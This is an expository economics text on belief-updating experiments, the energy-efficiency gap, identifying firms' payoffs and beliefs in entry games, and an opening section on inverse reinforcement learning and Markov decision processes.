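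Vilfort and Zhang find that some common calculations for passive designs can produce negative weights. They reanalysed the experiment by Kumar and colleagues using methods that reverse the signs correctly. With one of these methods, the estimated effect of expected growth fell by half for prices, by 40 percent for employment, and by two thirds for advertising budgets, where it was no longer statistically significant. The differences between methods were only marginally significant for prices and employment, and Vilfort and Zhang can't prove that negative weights caused them. But there is little reason to skip the correction, because it requires only the firms' original forecasts.

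Reversing the signs doesn't solve the other problem, that the people whose beliefs change most count most. Balla-Elliott argues that these will often be the people who care least. A homeowner considering refinancing has good reason to follow house prices, so a researcher's figures will hardly change her beliefs. Someone with no such plans may know little about prices and revise his beliefs a lot, but do nothing differently.

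Balla-Elliott's remedy, *local least squares*, compares people who react similarly to information. In an active design, we can see how far each person moves from their original belief towards the figure they are shown. Among people who move halfway, for instance, we compare those who saw the high figure with those who saw the low one, adjusting for their original beliefs. We do the same for every other fraction, then average the results so that each person counts equally. In a before-and-after design, we compare people who revised their beliefs by a given amount with people who hardly revised them.

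The table shows Balla-Elliott's results for six experiments, with standard errors in brackets. The units differ between rows.

| Belief and choice | Standard estimate | Counting people equally |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pay and choice of college subject | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.87 (0.33) |
| Expected house prices and investment in housing | 1.15 (0.23) | 1.80 (0.38) |
| Gender pay gap and support for equality policies | 0.10 (0.03) | 0.16 (0.04) |
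| Own risk of unemployment and demand for a recession forecast | 0.76 (0.44) | 0.88 (0.37) |
| Expected economic growth and firms' employment | 0.47 (0.19) | 1.79 (0.47) |
| Expected turnout at a protest and willingness to join | 0.68 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.13) |

Five of the six estimates increase, but the evidence is weaker for some than for others. The unemployment estimate depends on how similar people must be before we compare them. With broader groups, it drops to 0.59 or 0.35, below the standard figure. The protest experiment had a passive design, in which nobody can see how the comparison group would have reacted to the information. Balla-Elliott had to predict this from people's other characteristics, which requires a strong assumption.

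For employment, Vilfort and Zhang's correction reduces the estimate, whereas Balla-Elliott's increases it nearly fourfold. The two are compatible because Balla-Elliott starts from a calculation that has already reversed the signs. But the same experiment can evidently support very different conclusions about how much growth forecasts matter, depending on which firms are given the most weight. The standard estimate, with the signs corrected, may still be the right one for a government predicting the effect of an information campaign, since a campaign also has the most influence on people whose beliefs it changes most.

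The first row of the table uses Wiswall and Zafar's first- and second-year students, without the largest revisions. Counting every student equally raises β from less than a quarter to about half of the 1.64 obtained by comparing different students. Pay may therefore matter considerably more to students than Wiswall and Zafar thought, although the new estimate is imprecise.

Neither calculation can include people whose beliefs don't change. For example, a student who cares so much about pay that she has already looked up every figure will learn nothing from the statistics, so the experiment can't show how she would respond if her expectations changed.

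## Do buyers who pass over efficient products misjudge the savings or want something else?

Economists have argued for almost fifty years about why people turn down efficient products that seem to pay for themselves. An efficient air conditioner or car often costs more to buy but saves enough on energy to make up the difference within a few years, and many people still choose the cheaper model. They may underestimate the savings, or they may have good reasons that the calculation leaves out.

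*Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2012) defines the *energy-efficiency gap* as the difference between the level of efficiency that would minimise people's costs and the level they choose. One large estimate came from the consultancy McKinsey, which calculated in 2009 that investing $520 billion would save Americans more than $1.2 trillion in energy and cut their energy use outside transport by 23 percent.

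### One refusal, many explanations

Suppose a shopper refuses to pay 100 dollars more for an air conditioner that would save her 20 dollars a year for ten years. The savings add up to 200 dollars, but most people value money later less than money now. Her *discount rate*, *r*, is the yearly return she requires before she will wait. Let *S* be the amount she expects to save each year, and *h* the amount she would pay to avoid the efficient model's drawbacks, such as noise. She will refuse if

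$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{S}{(1+r)^t} - h < 100$$

If she expects the full 20 dollars and sees no drawbacks, her refusal implies a discount rate above about 15 percent. But she may discount at only 5 percent and refuse because she expects to save less than 13 dollars a year or expects the machine to last only five years. She may also have all the facts right but see drawbacks in the efficient model that she would pay 55 dollars to avoid. Milder versions of these explanations can combine. She would also refuse if she discounted at 10 percent, expected to save 18 dollars a year and saw drawbacks she would pay 15 dollars to avoid.

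A buyer who applies a high discount rate to future savings may be impatient, or she may be patient but able to borrow only at a high interest rate.

### Implied discount rates

Hausman (1979), in *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables*, expressed the whole gap as a discount rate. He studied 65 purchases of room air conditioners by households choosing between low, medium and high efficiency. In his main estimate, they would accept about 23 cents a year in extra running costs to save one dollar on the purchase price. If an air conditioner lasts about ten years, this implies a discount rate of 26 percent. When Hausman allowed efficient models to last longer, the rate fell to 15 percent.

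Hausman presumed that households made informed choices, because air conditioners used a third or more of their electricity in summer, but his results don't test this. The implied discount rate fell from 39 percent for households earning about 10,000 dollars to 9 percent for those earning about 35,000, though these groups had only 15 and 8 households. Poorer households may have had to borrow on credit cards, which charged 18 percent in most states. But they may also have known less about running costs, and Hausman thought a public information campaign might help them more than others.

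A reply in the same journal, *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables: comment*, gives discount rates of 45 to 300 percent for refrigerators. At 300 percent, a person would rather have 1 dollar today than 3.90 dollars in a year. If these rates measured only patience, they should be similar for refrigerators and air conditioners. Attention may explain part of the difference. In Allcott and Greenstone's more recent figures, lifetime energy costs are about five times the purchase price for an air conditioner but only a third of it for a refrigerator, so shoppers have less reason to find out what a refrigerator costs to run.

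We can also measure patience separately. In NBER's *Individual Discount Rates and Energy-Efficient Purchasing*, Newell and Siikamäki asked 1,200 American homeowners to choose between 1,000 dollars now and a larger sum in a year. About half would wait for 1,124 dollars, which suggests their discount rate is no more than about 11 or 12 percent. People with low incomes, low credit scores or less education tended to have higher rates.

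If our shopper discounts at 11 percent, the air conditioner's savings are worth 118 dollars to her, so impatience alone can't explain why she refuses to pay 100 dollars. She must expect to save less than 17 dollars a year, or dislike the efficient model by at least 18 dollars. This assumes she is as patient about electricity bills as about payments in a survey. Economists still infer discount rates from purchases. *Implicit discount rates and energy efficiency gap in air conditioning* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) does so for air conditioners in China.

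### Are the savings real?

Shoppers may be right to doubt the advertised savings. Allcott and Greenstone cite several studies in which engineers overestimated how much energy people would save by insulating their homes, sometimes by a lot. Under an American programme for low-income households, the average job cost $2,600 and reduced gas bills by about $260 a year. The improvements would only just repay their cost if they lasted ten years, but would return 7.8 percent a year if they lasted twenty.

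The calculations can also leave out costs. The American government gives small and medium-sized firms free energy audits, and firms rejected nearly half of the investments that the auditors expected to pay back quickly. Their reasons included staff shortages, inconvenience to employees and possible problems with the equipment. Some of these may have been excuses, but the auditors' figures didn't include such costs.

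Unmeasured costs make it easy to argue in a circle. Analysts can attribute any refusal to hidden costs if they are sure that people are well informed, or to ignorance if they are sure that there are no hidden costs. Allcott and Greenstone point out that to show someone is making a mistake, we need to know everything that person cares about.

Allcott and Greenstone conclude that some people are poorly informed, but that the evidence doesn't support claims of a widespread gap and that the true losses are much smaller than McKinsey's figures suggest. Nadel and Langer reply in *Is There an Efficiency Gap?* that a broader look at the data doesn't support this conclusion. They wrote for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which promotes efficiency policies. But Allcott and Greenstone also say that much of the research falls short of modern standards, and its failure to establish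 a gap is therefore not strong evidence that none exists.

### What car prices reveal

Economists have looked for better evidence in how car prices respond to gasoline prices. When gasoline becomes more expensive, a used Honda Civic should gain value relative to a used Honda Accord of the same age, which burns more fuel. Comparing the prices of efficient and inefficient cars at a single time wouldn't isolate the value of fuel savings, because efficient cars are usually also smaller and less luxurious. Those differences stay the same when gasoline prices change. The method still relies on the assumption, called an exclusion restriction, that gasoline prices affect what each car costs to run but not how much people like it.

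The method removes the effect of fixed differences between the cars, but not the ambiguity between beliefs and patience. Suppose one car uses 100 gallons a year less than another, and both will last ten years. If gasoline rises permanently by a dollar a gallon, the efficient car saves its owner another 100 dollars a year, worth 772 dollars today at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the difference between the two cars' prices changes by only 556 dollars, buyers could be paying just 72 cents for each dollar of fuel savings. They could also be valuing the savings fully and discounting at about 12 percent, or discounting at 5 percent and expecting the increase in gasoline prices to last less than seven years.

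Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, used sales from about a fifth of American new-car dealerships between 1999 and mid-2008. When gasoline rose by a dollar, the price of used cars in the most efficient quarter rose by 1,945 dollars relative to those in the least efficient quarter. For new cars, the relative price changed by only 354 dollars, but the market share of the most efficient quarter rose by 21 percent and that of the least efficient quarter fell by 27 percent.

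Busse and colleagues calculated the discount rates that would explain these changes and found them close to the interest rates people paid on car loans, so they see little evidence that buyers undervalue fuel costs. They also review drafts by Allcott and Wozny and by Sallee, West and Fan, who instead estimated how much of a change in fuel costs shows up in car prices. Van Benthem, Houde and Gillingham, in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, used a correction to the official fuel-economy ratings of 1.6 million vehicles.

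| Study | What changed | What the analyst has to assume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busse and colleagues | Gasoline prices | Mileage, how long cars last, expected gasoline prices | Discount rates similar to those on car loans |
| Allcott and Wozny | Gasoline prices | The same, plus a discount rate | Buyers pay 72 cents per dollar of fuel costs |
| Sallee, West and Fan | Gasoline prices, for used cars with different mileages | The same, plus a discount rate | 80 to 100 cents |
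| Van Benthem and colleagues | Official ratings | A discount rate of 4 percent | 15 to 38 cents |

The choice of discount rate could explain much of the disagreement between the first three results, but it is less likely to explain the last one. If a car's fuel savings are spread evenly over ten years, paying 15 to 38 cents per dollar would require a discount rate between about 30 and 80 percent, far higher than the rates of most homeowners in Newell and Siikamäki's survey.

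However, buyers may not have noticed the corrected ratings. Filling stations display the price of gasoline on large signs, but a shopper has to look up a car's rating and then work out what it means in dollars. People who care about fuel costs could therefore respond to gasoline prices and still miss a correction to the ratings. The studies could then all be right, and the low figure would reflect what buyers knew rather than how much they valued saving money.

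### Telling car buyers what fuel will cost

In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (working paper 2017, journal article 2019), Allcott and Knittel asked car shoppers about their beliefs and then gave some of them better information. They ran one experiment at seven Ford dealerships and another online.

Many shoppers had little idea which car would cost less to run. When asked about the two cars they were most interested in, 45 percent at the dealerships and 59 percent online gave the same fuel cost for both, although the cars had different fuel-economy ratings. Another 8 percent in each group thought the car that cost more to fuel would cost less. Some of these answers were probably careless or rounded, but a shopper who really believed them could easily choose the wrong car.

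The errors did not clearly bias shoppers toward inefficient cars, though. The median shopper at the dealerships overestimated the fuel cost of their first-choice car by 20 percent, and the median online shopper was almost exactly right. If some people overestimate the savings from an efficient car and others underestimate them, accurate information will make efficient cars less appealing to the first group and more appealing to the second, and average fuel economy may not change.

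Allcott and Knittel showed the informed group what each car would cost to fuel, using the shopper's own mileage and expected gasoline price. To make the figures vivid, they compared the savings with other purchases, such as flights to Hawaii. Online shoppers had to answer a question about the figures correctly before they could continue. Months later, Allcott and Knittel asked everyone what they had bought. The table shows how the informed group differed from the rest, with standard errors in brackets.

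| | Dealerships | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 375 | 1,489 |
| Difference in fuel use, gallons per 100 miles | +0.11 (0.11) | +0.03 (0.04) |
| Largest plausible gain in miles per gallon | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| The same, after weighting the sample to resemble new-car buyers nationally | 3.14 | 0.62 |

The informed buyers chose slightly less efficient cars in both experiments, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The last two rows give the upper ends of 90 percent confidence intervals. Allcott and Knittel can also rule out, at the same confidence level, that information led more than about 6 percent of buyers to switch from the less efficient of their two favourite cars to the more efficient one.

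### What the null result leaves open

These results count against the idea that people buy inefficient cars simply because they never think about fuel or can't be bothered to do the arithmetic. In an earlier survey by Allcott, 40 percent of American car buyers said they hadn't thought about fuel costs when choosing. The experiments made people think about fuel and did the arithmetic for them, but on average they didn't buy more efficient cars.

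Many buyers may have wanted other things from a car. One dealership shopper who didn't complete the information session wanted a new Mustang "for enjoyment". But the same result could occur if buyers had mistaken beliefs that the information didn't correct. The information covered only a few cars, and only 49 percent of the dealership buyers and 35 percent of the online buyers bought one of the two models they had named at the start. The rest may have bought cars whose fuel costs they still misjudged.

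People may also have forgotten the figures. Immediately after seeing them, online shoppers said they would pay $92 less than the comparison group for an extra 5 miles per gallon. When Allcott and Knittel repeated the question 4 to 18 months later, the difference had disappeared. Forgetting can't easily explain the whole result, because people who bought soon after the experiment didn't choose more efficient cars either.

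Davis and Metcalf, in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (2016), found that showing people energy costs tailored to them significantly affected their choices between appliances. Allcott and Knittel point out that these choices were hypothetical and that participants made them right after seeing the information. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such figures when they have just seen them, but it does not show that a label would change what they buy months later.

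A null result is also weak evidence about whether a lack of credit holds buyers back. Someone who can't afford the more expensive car won't buy it, however well she understands the savings. If the official figures exaggerated the savings, giving them to shoppers would pass the error on to them.

### Standards, taxes and labels

The estimated net benefit of American fuel-economy standards depends heavily on whether buyers are making mistakes. For 2011 to 2025, the government's 2012 analysis put the cost of the standards at 125 billion dollars and the benefits to other people, mostly from reduced pollution and greater energy security, at 61 billion. Buyers' own savings, mostly on gasoline, came to 540 billion.

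If buyers had been misjudging fuel costs, those savings could make them better off. But if they had known the costs and chosen less efficient cars for their power or size, having to give these up would leave them worse off despite the savings on fuel. The standards would then need some other justification, such as benefits to other people or a problem among manufacturers that kept good cars off the market.

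Allcott and Knittel prove that, under certain assumptions, the best standard for correcting misjudged fuel costs raises average fuel economy by as much as perfect information would. The American standards called for an increase of 5.7 miles per gallon between 2005 and 2016, and 16.2 by 2025. Both are far above the largest plausible effects in the table, so the kinds of ignorance the experiments corrected can't justify them. A stricter standard could still make sense if people have other misconceptions or if the goal is to reduce pollution.

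If pollution is the only problem, Allcott and Greenstone favour a tax on energy, because it affects both which car people buy and how much they drive. A subsidy for efficient cars would leave people driving too much. If the problem is instead that buyers underestimate fuel costs, a tax high enough to correct their purchases would make them drive too little, and a subsidy would work better.

But a subsidy also changes the choices of people who weren't making a mistake. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) studied this kind of policy for light bulbs. Allcott and Knittel credit them, among others, with the rule that the correction should equal the average mistake among the people whose choices it would change. Suppose half of these people undervalue an efficient bulb by 4 dollars and the other half value it correctly. The best single subsidy is 2 dollars,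 which is too small for the first group and unnecessary for the second. A label that corrected the mistake would be better, because it would change only the choices of people who were mistaken.

A label doesn't help a shopper who can't borrow 100 dollars, and a standard that removes the cheaper air conditioner from the shops may leave her without one. Hausman warned that efficiency standards would fall hardest on poorer households for this reason. He suggested that electricity companies could buy efficient appliances and lease them to customers, who would pay for them as they saved on their bills. However, he recognised that these companies have little incentive to help customers use less electricity.

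## Can a firm's payoffs be recovered without assuming that it predicts its rivals correctly?

A firm deciding whether to enter a market usually has to guess what its rivals will do, because their choices affect its profit. Economists call this kind of situation a *game*. It differs from a shopper's choice of air conditioner, which requires her to forecast her electricity bills but not what other shoppers will buy. An analyst who sees only the players' choices in a game has to work out both their payoffs and their beliefs about one another.

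Most analysts assume that the players are in *equilibrium*, meaning that each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs match how often the other players make each choice. This is rational expectations applied to rivals, so the analyst can use how often a rival has entered similar markets as the firm's belief about how likely that rival is to enter.

The assumption that a firm predicts its rivals correctly is demanding. In *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016) point out that people may find it too hard to work out an opponent's best strategy, especially in a game they play only once. Many games also have several equilibria, and the players may expect different ones. In *Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium*, Xie (2018) adds that market conditions and government policies often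 change too much for firms to learn from experience.

### Weak competition or a wrong forecast?

Suppose a bakery chain is deciding which towns to open shops in, and a rival chain is making the same decision at the same time. A shop is worth *V* to the bakery if the rival stays out of the town and *V* − *C* if the rival opens there too. Staying out is worth nothing. Each chain also has costs in each town that neither the other chain nor the analyst can see. If these hidden costs vary in the way the logit rule assumes, the bakery's log odds of opening are

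$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = V - C\,b$$

where *b* is the probability the bakery gives to the rival opening.

The rival, which delivers bread from a warehouse, opens in 20 percent of towns far from the warehouse and 60 percent of those near it. Say the bakery's log odds are only 0.4 lower in the near towns. If the bakery knows how often the rival opens, *b* is 0.4 higher there, so *C* is 1. But if it thinks the rival opens in 30 percent of far towns and 40 percent of near ones, *b* is only 0.1 higher, so *C* is 4. The bakery's weak response could mean that the rival does it little harm, or that the bakery doesn't realise how much more often the rival opens near the warehouse.

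A regulator considering a merger between the two chains would want to know which explanation is right. If the bakery learned the true figures, it would also change its plans much more in the second case than in the first.

### Testing the forecast without knowing the profits

The rival's distance from its warehouse affects the rival's costs. We can assume that it affects the bakery's profit only by changing what the rival does, so *V* and *C* are the same at every distance. This assumption is an exclusion restriction. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, suggests other variables that might work this way, such as the prices a rival pays for its inputs or whether it already operates in a market.

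Now suppose that we have data for three distances:

| Distance from the rival's warehouse | How often the rival opens | Bakery's log odds of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Near | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Subtracting the log odds for far towns from those for medium or near towns removes *V*. Dividing one difference by the other then removes *C*:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{medium}}-\ell_{\text{far}}}{\ell_{\text{near}}-\ell_{\text{far}}} = \frac{-C\,(b_{\text{medium}}-b_{\text{far}})}{-C\,(b_{\text{near}}-b_{\text{far}})} = \frac{b_{\text{medium}}-b_{\text{far}}}{b_{\text{near}}-b_{\text{far}}}$$

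Here ℓ is the log odds. The left side is (0.4 − 1.0)/(−0.8 − 1.0) = 1/3, so a third of the total change in the bakery's belief happens between far and medium towns. If its beliefs were correct, the ratio would be (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 1/2. The bakery's beliefs must therefore be wrong for at least one distance, whatever its profits are.

This conclusion depends on the exclusion restriction. If towns at a medium distance were worth 0.3 units more to the bakery than the others, perhaps because they lie on busier roads, correct beliefs would fit all three log odds exactly. The logit rule matters less in this example, since the ratio would still be about 0.33 if the hidden costs followed a normal distribution. In *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, Xie (2022) assumes no particular distribution.

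The test also needs a lot of data. With 100 towns at each distance, the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 could easily be due to chance. We would need roughly 600 towns at each distance for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that the bakery's beliefs are correct. If its log odds in medium towns were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the ratio would be 1/2. Correct beliefs would then fit, with *C* at 4.5, but so would beliefs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with *C* at 9. The test can detect a belief that changes too little between some distances and too much between others, but not one that changes half as much as it should between all of them.

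### From the ratio to the profits

The ratio leaves two things unknown, namely the bakery's belief at one distance and how much its belief changes between two distances. Knowing its beliefs at any two distances would settle both. The analyst might ask the bakery for these beliefs or assume that they are correct at two distances. If we assume the latter, the result depends on which two we choose:

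| Distances at which beliefs are correct | Implied beliefs (far, medium, near) | *V* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far and medium | 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Far and near | 0.20, 0.33, 0.60 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Medium and near | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

All three rows fit the bakery's choices exactly, but the harm from competition is twice as large in the last row as in the first.

We can still find a minimum for *C* without choosing a row. A probability can't change by more than 1, so a fall of 1.8 in the log odds means that *C* is at least 1.8. This assumes only that the bakery knows the rival opens more often near its warehouse than far from it.

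### McDonald's and Burger King in Britain

McDonald's opened its first British restaurant in 1974 but didn't expand beyond the London area until 1981. As it and Burger King spread across the country, each had to guess where the other would go next. In an earlier draft of *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, Aguirregabiria (2019) reports that Burger King was much less likely to open another restaurant in a market where it already had several, but that, oddly, the number of McDonald's restaurants there made almost no difference. McDonald's did respond to the number of Burger Kings.

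According to Aguirregabiria, standard equilibrium models of firms selling substitutes can't explain this. Competition might have hurt McDonald's much more than it hurt Burger King, or Burger King might have been bad at predicting what McDonald's would do.

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) estimates the chains' profits and beliefs together. The calculations are more complicated than in the bakery example because both chains had to think about future years, but they rely on the same kind of exclusion restriction. A chain's own restaurants from the previous year affect its profit this year, because it has already paid to open them and can open others nearby more cheaply. The paper assumes that the rival's restaurants from the previous year matter only because they help the chain predict what the rival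 will do this year.

To fix the level of the beliefs, Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that each chain predicted its rival correctly in markets close to the rival's existing restaurants, and they left its beliefs unrestricted farther away. They found significant evidence of mistaken beliefs. When they instead assumed that beliefs were correct everywhere, their estimate of how much competition reduced profits was substantially smaller. The bakery example shows why this can happen. If a firm doesn't notice how much its rival's behaviour differs between markets, its own behaviour won't differ much either. An analyst who assumes the firm did notice will conclude that competition has little effect on its profits.

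Firms plausibly know more about markets near their rivals' restaurants, but we can't confirm from the chains' choices that their beliefs there were exactly right. Aguirregabiria and Magesan note in their 2012 working paper that an analyst could instead use beliefs reported by the firms, if such data existed.

The exclusion restriction might also fail. Toivanen and Waterson (2001), in *Market Structure and Entry*, studied the same industry between 1991 and 1995 and found that each chain was more likely to open where the other already had a restaurant. They suggest that a chain may take its rival's presence as a sign that there are plenty of customers. If so, the rival's existing restaurants also change the profit a chain expects from a market, even if it expects nothing new from the rival. Burger King might then have competed hard with McDonald's and predicted it well, while signs of strong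 demand offset the threat of competition.

### McDonald's and KFC in China

Xie studied how many of their restaurants McDonald's and KFC kept open at night in different parts of China. He used the fact that the chains often had different numbers of restaurants in the same area, instead of assuming that some beliefs were correct.

Suppose KFC has two restaurants in a town and McDonald's has one. KFC can open none, one or two at night, so its choices give us two log odds, one for opening one restaurant rather than none and another for opening two rather than none. Both depend on the same belief, *b*, about whether the McDonald's will stay open:

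$$\ell_1 = V_1 + D_1 b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_2 = V_2 + D_2 b$$

*V* is the value of opening that many restaurants if the McDonald's closes at night, and *D* is the change in that value if it stays open. Solving both equations for *b* and setting the results equal gives

$$\frac{\ell_1 - V_1}{D_1} = \frac{\ell_2 - V_2}{D_2}$$

This equation contains no belief, so it holds whatever KFC expects McDonald's to do. It can't determine all four payoffs, but it rules out many combinations of them. Xie proves that the analyst can learn much more if the number of restaurants also varies between towns. The analyst can then identify each chain's payoff when the rival opens nothing at night, and knowing one belief is enough to determine the effect of the rival's choices. Even without that belief, the analyst can tell whether the rival's opening makes a chain more or less willing to open, and can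 put a lower bound on the size of the effect.

In Xie's estimates, KFC underestimated how long McDonald's would stay open in high-income areas, and he rejected the hypothesis that KFC's beliefs were correct. KFC tended to extend its hours when it expected McDonald's to do so, but this response was no longer statistically significant when he assumed equilibrium. A researcher who made that assumption might have concluded that the chains chose their hours independently, and that a law allowing longer hours would not lead them to extend their hours in response to each other.

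Xie's estimates also suggest that a restaurant open at night can take some of its competitor's daytime customers. His method assumes that the number of restaurants a rival has affects a chain's profit only through how many the rival opens at night. That may not be quite true, since a rival with more restaurants also competes more during the day. Chains may also build more restaurants where they expect more business. Xie corrects for this second problem, as Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018) explain in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*.

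### Using costs, later years or a theory of mistakes

Sometimes the analyst has separate information about profits. Hortaçsu and Puller had data on the costs of firms selling electricity in Texas, so they could compare each firm's bids with what it should have bid. The large firms bid about as well as they could, but the small ones offered less power than they could have sold at a profit. According to Aguirregabiria and Jeon's review, these mistakes wasted more than the large firms' market power did. Hortaçsu and Puller interviewed traders and concluded that small firms couldn't afford skilled bidding departments. Without the cost data, the small firms would have looked as if they had high costs.

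Another approach is to assume that beliefs become correct over time. After Britain deregulated its electricity market, firms' bids varied widely and changed often during the first year. The range narrowed sharply in the second year, and bids were very stable after three years, although demand and costs had hardly changed. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes took this as evidence that firms were learning about their rivals. An analyst can estimate profits from the stable period and then use them to infer what firms believed in the first year. This assumes that nothing else about profits changed and that bids settled down because firms had learned to predict one another, although learning to collude could also have stabilized bids.

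Goldfarb and Xiao instead assumed a particular pattern of mistakes when they studied firms entering American local telephone markets. In their model, the least sophisticated managers ignore their rivals. Managers at the next level think all their rivals do this, and those at higher levels expect a mixture of the levels below their own. Suppose two firms each have a *V* of 1.9 and a *C* of 4.5. A manager who ignores the rival enters 87 percent of the time. A manager who expects the rival to do so enters 12 percent of the time, and one who thinks the rival is equally likely to be either type enters 42 percent of the time.

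Large differences between similar firms in the same market suggest that some managers are not very sophisticated. These differences help separate beliefs from profits, because a low average entry rate alone could come from either strong competition or managers who overestimate their rivals' willingness to enter. Goldfarb and Xiao found that better-educated managers tended to reason at higher levels, and that the average level was higher in 2002 than in 1998, perhaps because less able managers had failed. But their estimates could be wrong if managers make other kinds of mistakes.

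### Bounds from rationality

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a pattern of mistakes can assume only that every player is rational, that every player knows this, that every player knows the others know it, and so on. Economists call behaviour that fits these assumptions *rationalizable*. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer showed in 2008 that these assumptions don't determine payoffs and beliefs exactly, but under fairly mild conditions they do limit the values that some of the payoffs can take, as Aguirregabiria and Jeon report.

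In the towns near the rival's warehouse, the bakery's log odds of opening are −0.8. Suppose we know that *V* is 1.9. Then *Cb* must be 2.7. If we assume only that the bakery is rational, *b* can be as high as 1, so *C* is at least 2.7. Now suppose the rival would open in at most 73 percent of these towns even if it were certain to face no competition. If the bakery knows this and knows that the rival is rational, *b* is at most 0.73, so *C* is at least 3.7.

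Further steps of reasoning can narrow the range of possible beliefs, but not always to a single point. Suppose *V* is 1 and *C* is 2 for both chains. Rationality alone implies that each opens between 27 and 73 percent of the time. If each also knows that the other is rational, the range is 39 to 61 percent, and further steps narrow it toward the equilibrium of 50 percent. But if *V* is 3 and *C* is 6, the range never gets narrower than 7 to 93 percent. The game then has several equilibria, including two in which one chain opens 93 percent of the time and the other 7 percent. Both chains could reason perfectly and still have wrong beliefs, because each might expect the other to stay out.

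### Laboratory games

Asking firms directly for their beliefs is difficult. Most business surveys record only whether managers expect something to rise, fall or stay the same, and a firm may not want to reveal what it thinks its competitors will do. Paying for accurate answers, as scoring rules do, could be very expensive, because a firm may lose more by revealing its forecast than a researcher can afford to pay. Aguirregabiria and Jeon knew of no study that had used scoring rules with firms.

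In the laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs themselves. Aguirregabiria and Xie propose having people play several versions of a game in which their own payments stay the same but their opponent's payments change. This design creates the exclusion restriction, so researchers can test whether beliefs are correct without assuming that people are risk-neutral.

Aguirregabiria and Xie applied the idea to an existing experiment by Goeree and Holt, in which 50 students played matching pennies. The first player earned 80 cents if the two players' choices differed and 40 cents if they matched. The other player's reward for one of the matching outcomes was 320 cents in one version and 44 in another. The first player should be indifferent between the two options when she thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either. This fixes one point on the scale of beliefs, so the test needs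 only two versions of the game instead of three. Their results suggest that students in the first role correctly predicted how their opponents would react to the different rewards. But only 25 students played this role, so the test could easily have missed moderate errors.

In a second experiment, by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, people did better by cooperating only if others cooperated too. Aguirregabiria and Xie found that people in this experiment overestimated the chance of successful cooperation when it was hard to achieve and underestimated it when it was easy. The estimated utility function was also unusual, because the value of an extra unit of money rose at first and then fell at higher amounts. An analyst who had assumed a standard risk-averse utility function might have mistaken part of the effect of this shape on people's choices for an error in belief.

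The exclusion restriction can fail even in the laboratory if people care about what their opponents earn. When the opponent's payment rises, a generous player may change her choice to help the opponent get it, without changing her forecast. Aguirregabiria (2020) mentions a later design with Xie that allows for such preferences.

Researchers can also ask players what they expect their opponents to do. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker did this in 2008 with 14 games and found that, on average, people's choices were not the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games. People seemed to think more about their opponents' incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. Rutström and Wilcox found in 2009 that asking for beliefs before a game can change how people play it, so even if a stated belief is accurate, we may learn little from it about how the person would have played if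 nobody had asked.

Stated beliefs can still be more useful than the assumption that people predict each other correctly. Manski showed that an even split in the ultimatum game can come from fairness or from fear of refusal. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) had a large representative sample of Dutch people play this game. They asked the proposers how likely each offer was to be accepted, and used the answers to estimate how much people disliked unequal splits. A model using these stated beliefs predicted people's choices much better than one that assumed rational expectations, including choices not used in the estimation.

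## Why can inverse reinforcement learning mistake a false belief for a goal?

When McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in Britain, each opening changed what the chain could profitably do in later years. *Reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, deals with sequences of decisions like these. An algorithm learns by trial and error to make decisions that collect as much *reward* as possible, a number for how good each step is. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses what somebody did to infer the reward they were pursuing.

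Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning when a reward is hard to write down. It is much harder to define what a robot should aim for when it scrambles an egg than to define winning at chess, so it may be easier to show the robot how. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend better routes. But the standard methods assume that the people they learn from know how the world works. If a driver avoids a route because of a false belief, these methods will infer that she dislikes the route.

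### Decisions that affect later decisions

The usual model is the *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- A *state*, *s*, is the situation the decision maker is in, such as her position on the road. (In Savage's theory, a state was a way the uncertain facts could turn out.)
- An *action*, *a*, is something she can do in that state.
- The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is what she gets straight away from taking that action there.
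- The *transition probability*, *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), is the chance that the action takes her to state *s*′ next.
- The *discount factor*, β, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. It is usually a little below 1.

Her *world model* is the set of transition probabilities she believes in, which may not be the true ones. If she chooses by the logit rule, three equations describe her behaviour:

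$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

*Q* is the value of an action, including everything she expects to follow from it. *V* is the value of being in a state, and *P* is how often she takes each action there.

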